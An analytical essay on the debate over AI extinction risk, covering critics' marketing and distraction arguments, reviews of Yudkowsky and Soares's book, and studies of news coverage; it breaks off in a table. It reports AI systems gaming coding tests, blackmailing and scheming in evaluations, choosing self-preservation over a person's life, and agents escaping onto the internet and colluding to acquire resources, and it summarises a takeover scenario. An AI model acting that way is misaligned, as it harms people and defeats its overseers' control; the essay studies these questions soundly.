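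Price's principle is a good reason not to drop the subject, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. A small sum spent on a known fault in hiring software may achieve more than a large sum spent on a problem nobody knows how to solve. Price also had a stake in the debate, since he co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He noted that the other side had experts too, and that major figures in the field disagree. He complained that Nature's editors had dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", and called them a magician's sleight of hand, without being nearly certain enough to justify it.

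### How would a warning sell anything?

The marketing objection is that warning customers a product may kill them helps to promote it, because investors who hear that a machine could end civilisation conclude that it must be extremely capable. Weiss-Blatt argued early on, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, that the prospect of a superintelligent machine helps OpenAI to attract staff and money. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech called the general pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. New Lines Magazine made the point in the headline of its reply to the pause letter, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

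The claim that extinction warnings advertise the product can mean that executives are lying, or only that they profit from warnings they believe. The evidence is against the first version. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Turing already expected machines to take control. OpenAI was founded in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, partly out of fear of a rogue superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He was boasting, but his examples include a founder of DeepMind who posted there early on. Since people held this belief before they had anything to sell, they probably didn't invent it as marketing, although it did help to raise money from the start.

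Some of the people giving warnings also gain little from them or lose by them.

- Hinton gave up his position at Google, and a former employer's share price is a poor reason to frighten people.
- The professors who signed the statement mostly had no AI product. They might gain grants or attention, which is a weaker motive.
- Yudkowsky earns his living from the subject, and Weiss-Blatt called this kind of work "AI Panic as a Business". That is a motive to exaggerate the danger, but hardly to advertise the companies, since he wants governments to shut their largest projects down.
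- Chief executives have the most to gain, so their word deserves the most suspicion.

Warnings benefit AI companies less clearly than critics assume. A warning may attract investors and ambitious engineers, and it may give the company influence when governments write the rules. It also invites regulation, frightens customers and gives employees a reason to leave. AI shares fell during the wave of warnings in September 2026, though the warnings may not have been the cause. A company's claim that its own unreleased model is alarmingly powerful is much closer to an advertisement than a warning that anybody's superintelligence would kill us, because only the first makes the company look better than its rivals.

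In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, described studying more than seventy television commercials for AI. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, and some of the commercials show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. So companies seem to present AI as handy and harmless in their paid advertising. If warnings of doom help sell AI, it must be to investors, and Serazio offers no evidence about what investors thought.

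### Motive and trust

Even if executives warn of extinction to advertise their products, the warnings could still be true. At most, the motive makes the warnings worthless as evidence. The same applies to a man who predicts a cure for ageing because he is afraid to die. Readers would then have to rely on the arguments and on people with less to gain, and they may still end up worried.

Motive matters much more to a second claim that often accompanies the first. Richard Seymour described it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) as the argument that if conscientious people don't build the machine, worse people will. An executive who says this is asking the public to believe in the danger and also to trust the company's judgement about when to stop. A company that loses money by stopping is a bad judge of that. Someone who fully accepts the danger therefore has more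 reason to worry about the company's motives than someone who thinks it is science fiction.

### The columns of autumn 2026

Both objections became prominent again after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI might kill everyone. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argued that people who blindly believe such warnings miss real risks such as economic upheaval.

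In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (the Intercept, 2026), Lennard set aside what the executives believed and argued that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms of data centres and AI weapons. As evidence, she noted that the executives spoke just as opposition to data centres was growing and New York was banning AI from classrooms. But they also spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, and had said much the same in 2023. The opposition she described developed during three years of extinction talk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk distracts people. Lennard herself mentioned the falling shares.

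Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, admitted in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) that he had often accused the industry of "doom marketing". He still told his readers that AI would not exterminate them. But he thought fear of extinction might strengthen the movement against big technology companies, in which case worries about extinction and present harms would support each other.

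Philip Ball wrote in Prospect that the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he described Hinton telling the BBC's Newsnight that a risk above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wrote that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. That makes the critic's task too easy, because reframing won't help if the probability really is above 10%.

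Serazio opened his Fortune column by describing an AI panic, then revealed that it dated from March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He conceded more, writing that the risks can be real and that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". By his account, the marketing objection is no reason to think a warning is wrong.

The most useful of these pieces is Gary Marcus's newsletter post *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus defended Coxon against people who had called him a junior employee or a Democratic operative, and accepted that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe what they say. He thought that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually and that AI poses many real risks, but he denied that anyone had convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human. People who warn of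 extinction can try to answer this objection because it is about a specific premise.

Marcus also argued that a decade of such talk had made the companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time. Investors did put in a lot of money over those years, but the products were also improving, and he didn't try to separate the two causes. One way to do so would be to compare investment in companies whose leaders warn of extinction with investment in similar companies whose leaders dismiss the risk.

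Seymour didn't doubt that Coxon and other insiders were sincere, but he was the only one of these writers to dispute that the machine has goals. He argued that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, so what researchers call its goals are just regularities in its output and can't cause anything. This argument resembles the consciousness objection and fails for a similar reason, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to win.

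### *Obsolete* and its reviewers

The journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* sorts people in this debate into three camps. Worriers think AGI is possible and probably catastrophic, accelerationists want it as fast as possible, and critics think it is mostly hype. Christopher Webb described some surprising alliances between these camps in his Jacobin review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Critics and worriers both want to restrain the industry, but critics and accelerationists both say that hypothetical threats shouldn't decide today's policy. The distraction objection therefore also helps people who want no restraint at all.

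Lovely calls himself a reformer. He argues that chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves and a future AGI that threatens everyone's security have the same causes: "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". If he is right, rules that hold companies accountable for their products would help with both problems, so nobody has to choose between them.

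A duty to report serious incidents, or to let outsiders test a model before its release, would help against both present harms and the risk of extinction. But a pause in training larger models would do nothing about fake pornography made with existing ones, and a law against biased hiring software would not stop a superintelligence. Legislators still have to decide which danger to address first when the remedies differ.

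Webb began with a friend, a software engineer, who has come to dread a colleague asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" The friend minds the loss of standing more than having the problem taken from him. Webb thought that Lovely, who takes the broader view of political economy, had dealt very successfully with most of the rival camps' arguments. The venue may partly explain Webb's praise, since Lovely had earlier written a cover story on AI for Jacobin.

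Vox interviewed Lovely under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other", and its writer Marina Bolotnikova praised him for rising above the "warring tribes", a line he reprints on the book's website. But before the book came out, a writer for the Hoover Institution had put him in one of the tribes, complaining of a misleading choice between machines and humans, with prophets like Dario Amodei of Anthropic on one side and prophets like Lovely on the other. The book's subtitle, about a race to replace us, does give the impression of such a choice.

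### Who pays for the warnings?

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argued that two overlapping movements are behind most of the warnings and that reporters have missed this. The rationality movement grew up around LessWrong, and effective altruism tries to direct charitable money to where it does the most good. She traced hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk to three donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, since convicted of fraud. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, but reporters who quote it seldom mention the money.

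She has a point about disclosure. Some of the money reaches newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the Tarbell Center, which places journalists at news outlets and has effective altruist funding, grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as any other, but readers would probably like to know who pays the writers.

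She also found a commercial reason for alarming coverage, unrelated to donors. A Guardian journalist said in a since-deleted tweet that his article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

Her argument goes wrong when she treats the funding as an answer to the warnings. She wrote that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" but named none, and added that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" by now, though their validity matters more than anything else in the essay. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she objected to a film that set the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write it, but Hinton and Russell share his concern, and nobody can dismiss their credentials.

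Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Those are good questions, and reporters could also ask them of people who deny the danger. In November 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor advising President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). The following autumn Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI. Many came from accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups. Because Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing these attacks, he can't say what share of all the criticism came from them. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry.

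## How did critics review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies?

Two reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentioned Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction before Weiss-Blatt did. Yudkowsky published the book in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. On 5 October it was on The New York Times bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-books. The New Yorker included it in its best books of the year so far, and the Guardian put it among the best science and nature books of 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *One Year Closer*, an anniversary post, that Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

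Not everyone who endorsed the book fully accepted its argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, reprinted the endorsements from the book's website, including one from Jack Shanahan, a retired general. Shanahan doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but conceded that this might be a failure of imagination on his part.

### The argument

Kraus gave the clearest summary of the book's reasoning, which comes to six premises and a proposal.

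1. Companies will eventually be able to build a superintelligence. Some are already trying, nothing in physics reserves intelligence for brains, and AI that does AI research could speed up the work.
2. The superintelligence will have goals. A chess program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wanting" to win, without implying that the program feels anything. They argue that training a machine to succeed also trains it to want.
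3. Its goals won't be the ones its makers intended. Engineers don't write a modern AI line by line. They run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in new circumstances. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for having children, and we ended up with ice cream and contraception.
4. Pursuing those goals will kill us. The machine needn't hate anyone, because most very large projects would use up something we need, such as the oxygen in the air.
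5. We would lose any fight. Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.
6. Engineers get one try. They can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could.
7. Governments should therefore stop the research everywhere. An international authority would monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, publishing research into more powerful AI would be illegal, and states would bomb data centres as a last resort.

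The title's claim depends only on premises 2 to 6, since it is about what happens *if* somebody builds the machine. Premise 1 makes the proposal urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares also spend three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the planet. They offer it as one illustration of how people could lose, not as a forecast.

### The general press

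Stephen Marche reviewed the book for The New York Times together with *The AI Con*, which argues that AI is mostly hype. Besides making the Scientology comparison, he likened reading the book to being trapped in a room with irritating college students on their first mushroom trip. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not define their terms. Steven Adler, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, replied that they define superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. A critic who thinks those definitions are bad has to explain what is wrong with them.

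In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. Tom Whipple, the science editor of The Times in London, found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong.

Adam Becker, who wrote *More Everything Forever*, reviewed the book for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He called it condescending and shallow, and wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. But he described them as earnest and "just wrong", not grifters like many of the loudest voices on AI.

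In New Scientist, Jacob Aron called the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed", and concluded that people should work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Aron never identified the flaw, apart from disputing what it means for a machine to want something. If that was Aron's main objection, the chess program in premise 2 answers it well enough.

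Several critics were not persuaded by the book. Ian Leslie wrote in The Observer that it was "a lot of fun", but he wasn't convinced that superintelligence was imminent or that it would probably wipe out humanity. Gary Marcus, in The Times Literary Supplement, thought the situation worrying, though much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and advised readers to take the book with "an immense amount of salt". Steven Levy of Wired felt instinctively that the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but admitted that he couldn't be sure. Gareth Watkins was harsher, writing in the New Statesman that it was "not a serious book".

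The journalist James Ball (2025) panned the book in *The end is nigh*, published in The Spectator, which had already printed a favourable article by Paul Wood. Ball traced Yudkowsky's influence, through his fan fiction, to a crypto executive and a violent cult. He compared the book's parables to a school play about road safety. His better objections were that Yudkowsky and Soares skip over how today's AI would lead to a superintelligence, and that the treaty they propose could start a nuclear war. He doubted, for instance, that China would do nothing while America bombed North Korea over AI research.

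In *Book of the Day*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, Danyl McLauchlan (2025) also mockingly placed Yudkowsky among Silicon Valley's "druids, fascists, Buddhists, vegans". He then explained the argument carefully and ended by asking how many chances readers want to take with the species. He also passed on an objection that few other reviewers raised. If intelligent species usually build machines that destroy their makers and then harvest the stars for power, the night sky should be dark, yet we can see stars. This is some evidence that such machines are rare, but they would also be rare if hardly any planets produced a species able to build them.

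### Reviewers close to the subject

Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. She found it less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and advised newcomers to read those instead. Her main criticism was that he and Soares don't change their minds. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to go wrong when it rapidly improved itself. In 2025, he and Soares expect the values to go wrong because engineers don't write the AI by hand. Collier inferred that the facts about modern AI can't be the real basis for the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of how they argue, although a true conclusion can have more than one good argument.

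Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, agreed that companies must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe. He had hoped the book would alarm people who did not already agree, but he criticised its smug, tortuous prose, its poorly explained technical terms and its five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. He also wanted a better explanation of why a superintelligence would kill us, since humans have let monkeys survive. A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar question about horses in their online supplement, and that human activity now endangers more than half of all primate species. The primate example supports their point that a superintelligence could kill us as a side effect, since few people want monkeys to die out, but it also shows that a species can survive for a long time alongside a much cleverer one.

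*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, is by a reviewer who had debated roughly half of the book's claims with Yudkowsky for years. The reviewer readily accepted that humans would lose to a superintelligence, and compared human plans to contain it with five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid. Children can't fool their parents because they don't know what gives them away, such as superglue on their hands.

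The same reviewer found two assumptions that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. One is that nobody can build a superintelligence that only answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The first is important because most people who aren't worried are imagining a much better ChatGPT. The reviewer answered that companies are also spending billions on agents that act independently.

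The most thorough hostile review was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. The founders began by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they had an obvious interest in whether the book was right. The economist Robin Hanson objected that, by the book's reasoning, any large change would destroy everything of value. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Hanson had misread Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that we can learn nothing from training about what an AI will want, when their claim was weaker.

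### The reviews compared

The table gives each critic's most prominent points. The numbers refer to the list above, and a dash means the critic made no prominent point of that kind.

| Review | Verdict on the book | Premise disputed | Evidence or reason given | Style, character or past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marche, New York Times | Hostile | – | Says terms are undefined, but pages 4 and 20 define them | Scientology, students on mushrooms |
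| Shariatmadari, Guardian | Favourable | – | – | Praises its clarity |
| Becker, The Atlantic | Hostile | The case as a whole | Lack of scientific evidence | Condescending, though earnest |
| Aron, New Scientist | Readable but wrong | 2 (goals) | The meaning of "wanting" | Praises its readability |
| Leslie, The Observer | Fun but unconvincing | 1 (timing) and 4 (our deaths) | – | Praises its verve |
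| Marcus, Times Literary Supplement | Thoughtful but deeply flawed | The degree of danger | – | Praises the presentation |
| Watkins, New Statesman | Hostile | – | – | Says Yudkowsky made the world "sillier" |
| Ball, The Spectator | Hostile | 1 (the route), 4 (our deaths) and 7 (the treaty) | Rival powers would not trust each other | Parables, fan fiction, admirers |
| McLauchlan, New Zealand Listener | Favourable | Reports objections to 1 and 2 | Rising costs, visible stars | Mocks Silicon Valley thinkers |
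| Collier, Asterisk | Critical, but worried about AI | 6 (one try) | AI has improved fairly predictably | Says the pair never update their views |
| Hashim, Transformer | Critical, but accepts the danger | 4 (our deaths) | People keep monkeys | Smug, painful prose |
| The Argument | Critical, but accepts much of the danger | 2 (goals), 3 (wrong goals) and 7 (no waiting) | AI is already reliable on some tasks | Wanted a better editor |
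| Kraus, Lawfare | Vivid but unproven | 3 (wrong goals), 5 (we lose) and 6 (one try) | Engineers can test AIs and monitor them | Praises the prose |
| Barnett and colleagues, Mechanize | Hostile | 3 (wrong goals) and 6 (one try) | Training differs from evolution, and chatbots have become safer | Calls the method theology |
| Hanson | Hostile | 3 (wrong goals) and 6 (one try) | The reasoning would condemn any change | – |

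Collier, Hashim and The Argument's reviewer all took the danger seriously but faulted the book. Kraus came close to this position. He thought the case unproven but wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* said that the cause of AI safety "deserves better than this". These critics had mostly read longer versions of the argument, so they noticed the missing steps. Shariatmadari and Whipple recommended the book to general readers without dwelling on the gaps.

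Mowshowitz is an exception, because he knows the subject as well as any of the other critics and still thought the book was excellent. In his *Book Review*, he wanted to add only the word "probably" to the book's title. Aron, Leslie and Marcus had the opposite reaction to Hashim's, liking the writing but rejecting the conclusion. A reader therefore can't tell from a negative review whether the critic thinks AI is safe.

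Only some of the hostile critics wrote more about tone than about premises. About 330 of the 750 words in Ball's review are about the parables, the fan fiction and the people it inspired. Roughly 100 are about whether the danger is real, and 110 are about the treaty. The lines people quote from Marche and Watkins are mostly insults. After his Atlantic review, Becker discussed the book on video with Dave Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Karpf listed six highlights of the conversation, and only one states a clear objection to the argument, that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define intelligence. Others compare Yudkowsky to the founder of Scientology and to a precocious teenager.

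Barnett and colleagues and Hanson don't fit the pattern at all. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* was also scornful, but attacked the premises and the "daisy chain of thought experiments." McLauchlan is an exception in the other direction, since he mocked Yudkowsky's milieu but sided with Yudkowsky.

Reviewers discussed the book's style partly because Yudkowsky and Soares open nearly every chapter with a parable. A parable can make a premise easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for it. Barnett and colleagues made a substantive objection to the parables by counting words. In the chapter on why an AI's goals would go wrong, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented company and almost no research on real AI systems.

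### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on evolution to argue that an AI's goals won't be the ones its makers intended. Barnett and colleagues replied that natural selection can act only on an animal's genes, which hold much less information than its brain and nothing the animal has learned. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, directly adjusts every number in the system. They thought this process was more like upbringing than evolution. A child raised among people who all think it is wrong to lend money at interest will very likely grow up thinking so too. Kraus added that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes.

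These differences weaken the analogy a good deal. But the comparison with upbringing is also flawed, because the child starts with a human brain. A parrot in the same house would hear the same remarks about interest and wouldn't acquire the moral view. Closely controlling an AI's answers also doesn't give developers control over why it gives them. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. If training rewards a system for writing code that passes tests, the system can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

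The supplement gives five other kinds of example:

- In tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario in order to preserve themselves.
- Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that they are all human vices, and that Hitler was a real person. Collier likewise argued that the Bing chatbot that tried to break up Kevin Roose's marriage showed jealousy, which is hardly alien. The critics are right that these cases don't show alien goals. A reader of the Mechanize essay pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a human with unlimited power could be a disaster too. If so, AI could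 still be dangerous, but part of the book's case is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", which is harder to believe of a machine with recognisably human motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that chatbots' good behavior is very little evidence of what they want, because companies trained them over and over to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, objected that anyone could use the same reasoning to suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. But we trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, and the dispute is about whether AIs resemble people in this respect. The founders raised a stronger objection when they asked what observation would count against the theory, since a theory that fits both friendly and hostile chatbots hasn't yet predicted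 anything about chatbots.

Some evidence has come in since. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They also report that groups of the agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This behavior supports the premise that AIs will pursue goals in ways nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted to kill anyone.

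The reviewer at Changing Lanes had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review in 2026, the reviewer described an Anthropic experiment that might count against this objection. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that a *positive* grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The models seem to have had a steady preference that overrode the task, as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. But the preference was for sparing somebody from harm, so the result supports their premise that a capable AI will have goals better than their premise that those goals will be terrible.

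### The sudden leap

Collier thought the book's case depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves steadily, she argued, engineers will have more than one try, because they will be able to study systems nearly as capable as the dangerous ones and learn from their mistakes. She found only two sentences about such a leap in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to pass almost immediately from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein, but it has spent years between the two.

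Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast leap. In their supplement, he and Soares also address slow progress, using an analogy to dragons. They argue that if people raise unfriendly dragons and try to enslave them, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because the adults will one day join together and roast their keepers.

Yudkowsky is right that the one-try premise doesn't strictly require a sudden leap in ability. However gradually AIs improve, there will be a first time when they could defeat us if they tried, and no earlier test can fully reproduce it. An AI that wants to survive also has a reason to behave well until then. But the dragon story assumes that the dragons are hostile and on the same side, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that both would be true of AIs. Kraus noted that there could be billions of capable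 AIs by then, and that even imperfect training might keep them from all conspiring.

Barnett and colleagues gave Microsoft as an example of something between harmless and all-powerful, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice faults and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That record is good evidence that gradual correction works on AIs that can't resist it, but weaker evidence that it works on AIs that can. Microsoft also differs from an AI because it consists of people, who have to go on living in the world it affects.

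MIRI does have an argument for a leap. A month before the book, Yudkowsky and Soares published a separate statement of the case, *The Problem*, with their MIRI colleague Bensinger and several others (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* cites Go programs, which went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. The example shows that a leap can happen. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, with the result of each clear at once, and few other skills are so easy to practise.

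Kraus also doubted that society would sleepwalk towards superintelligence as it does in the story of Sable. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet its makers hardly test it for safety, and years of plague pass without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus was right to expect more suspicion than the story shows. When OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in 2026, people found out that AI was responsible. METR investigated, and by Yudkowsky and colleagues' account the public learned in August that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied. By contrast, Vera Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, a review of the German edition, found it unsettling how much of Sable's behaviour was close to reality, such as building up abilities in secret and spreading through company networks.

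### The certainty of the title

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival between 0.5% and 2%. He considered that confidence extreme and didn't share it, though he thought it much less absurd than being equally sure that we would survive.

Such confidence requires near certainty about every step. If a reader gives each of premises 2 to 6 a 90% chance of being true, provided the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 98%, the reader would have to be about 99.6% sure of each. There may be other routes to extinction, which would raise the total, but the critics' doubts about the evolution analogy and the sudden leap are enough to bring a reader well below 98%.

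The proposal to stop doesn't depend on that much certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine companies climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung pays five times as much as the one before, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. They admit that nobody knows whether the next rung is the one that explodes. The Argument's reviewer compared Yudkowsky's attitude to that of engineers who, if they thought a plane had an even chance of crashing, would ground it before investigating. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that superintelligence was imminent and did not find near-zero odds of survival credible, but agreed that building it with present knowledge would be profoundly dangerous. A reviewer in Arc found it hard to say with confidence whether Yudkowsky and Soares were right, but thought it unwise to dismiss them.

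The odds of extinction matter more for enforcing a ban. Hashim thought that all international agreements rest implicitly on the threat of force, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not need to dwell on bombing data centres. But somebody eventually has to decide whether to bomb one, and Ball was right that this could lead to nuclear war. Even a considerable risk of war may be worth taking if extinction is 98% likely without a ban, but if it is 5% likely, governments would have to compare the two dangers carefully, and much milder measures might be better.

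## When did news coverage of extinction risk grow, and what caused it?

Critics had seen more than two years of headlines about extinction by the time they reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while Moravec's reviewers in the 1980s had seen very few. Several researchers have measured how the coverage grew in between, but each counted something different, and the latest count stops in October 2024.

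Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, a blog post on an American political news site, describes readers as "flooded with articles about the threat of AI". Readers can feel this way even when reporters have not become more interested in the threat. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 50 of which mention extinction, and 6,000 the next year, 240 of which mention it. The idea is becoming more familiar, because readers meet it almost five times as often. But its share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 4%, which shows that it matters slightly less to people who write about AI.

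### Thirty years of The New York Times

The longest count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They started with more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016.

1. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which gave them more than 8,000.
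2. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate it from pessimistic to optimistic on a five-point scale, and tick any of a list of hopes and concerns. One concern was that humans lose control of powerful AI, with Skynet as an example.
3. They dropped the paragraphs that the workers judged to have little to do with AI.
4. They counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one worker had ticked it for at least one paragraph.
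5. They divided each year's total by the number of articles about AI that year.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. AI coverage as a whole also grew, and Fast wrote in a summary for the technology site HackerNoon that AI's share of everything the newspaper published more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016. The number of articles mentioning loss of control therefore probably much more than tripled.

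Mentions of loss of control grew from almost nothing, however. The workers found only 231 in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of extra articles could change the trend a lot. Counting a paragraph when only one worker had ticked it also let in some mistakes. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs didn't express the concern. Requiring two ticks removed those errors but missed 41% of the paragraphs that did express it.

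Loss of control is also a broader idea than extinction, since a company could lose control of its chatbot without anyone dying. One of their examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research because people might lose control of systems that do anything from waging war to chatting with customers.

Optimistic articles in the newspaper outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, the year Moravec predicted that robots would succeed humanity.

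The trend might have reflected the tastes of The New York Times's editors, so Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on five years of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Mentions of losing control of AI rose there too. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to the newspaper, though Reddit users often discuss what they have read in newspapers.

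Fast wrote in HackerNoon that experts had become more sceptical about radical near-term progress while the public had become more worried about it, and he feared that this would lead to badly considered regulation. His concern was reasonable in 2016, but AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, so the public's worry now looks less like a misunderstanding.

### "Existential risk" in the British press

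For a University of Nottingham blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". On 8 June 2023 she found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017. She thought the rise was probably due to advances in machine learning and ethical worries about algorithms. She surveyed the roughly 200 British articles year by year.

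The first article, from 2007, promoted a BBC series rather than warning of danger. In the series, the physicist Michio Kaku said that people were about to mould nature almost as they wished. The phrase "existential risk" became familiar in 2012, when Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Rees and the centre dominated the British articles for some time, and Elon Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Nerlich described the discussion as exploding.

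Her numbers are raw totals, so they don't show whether extinction took up a growing share of AI coverage. They also include only articles that contain the words "existential risk". An article quoting Hawking's remark that AI could spell the end of the human race would be left out if it didn't use that phrase. One that used the phrase and listed AI beside supervolcanoes would be included. Some of the growth may only mean that reporters had learned the phrase.

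An article can also match the search when no one in it expected extinction. In articles about existential risk, Rees said in 2022 that people are more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence, and wrote in June 2023 that AI would not bring the death of humanity.

### The effect of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. A program labelled each sentence about AI by what it described, such as a warning or a risk. Two people also separately judged what 400 of the sentences about danger said about AI, so the last two rows of the table give two figures.

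| Measure | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
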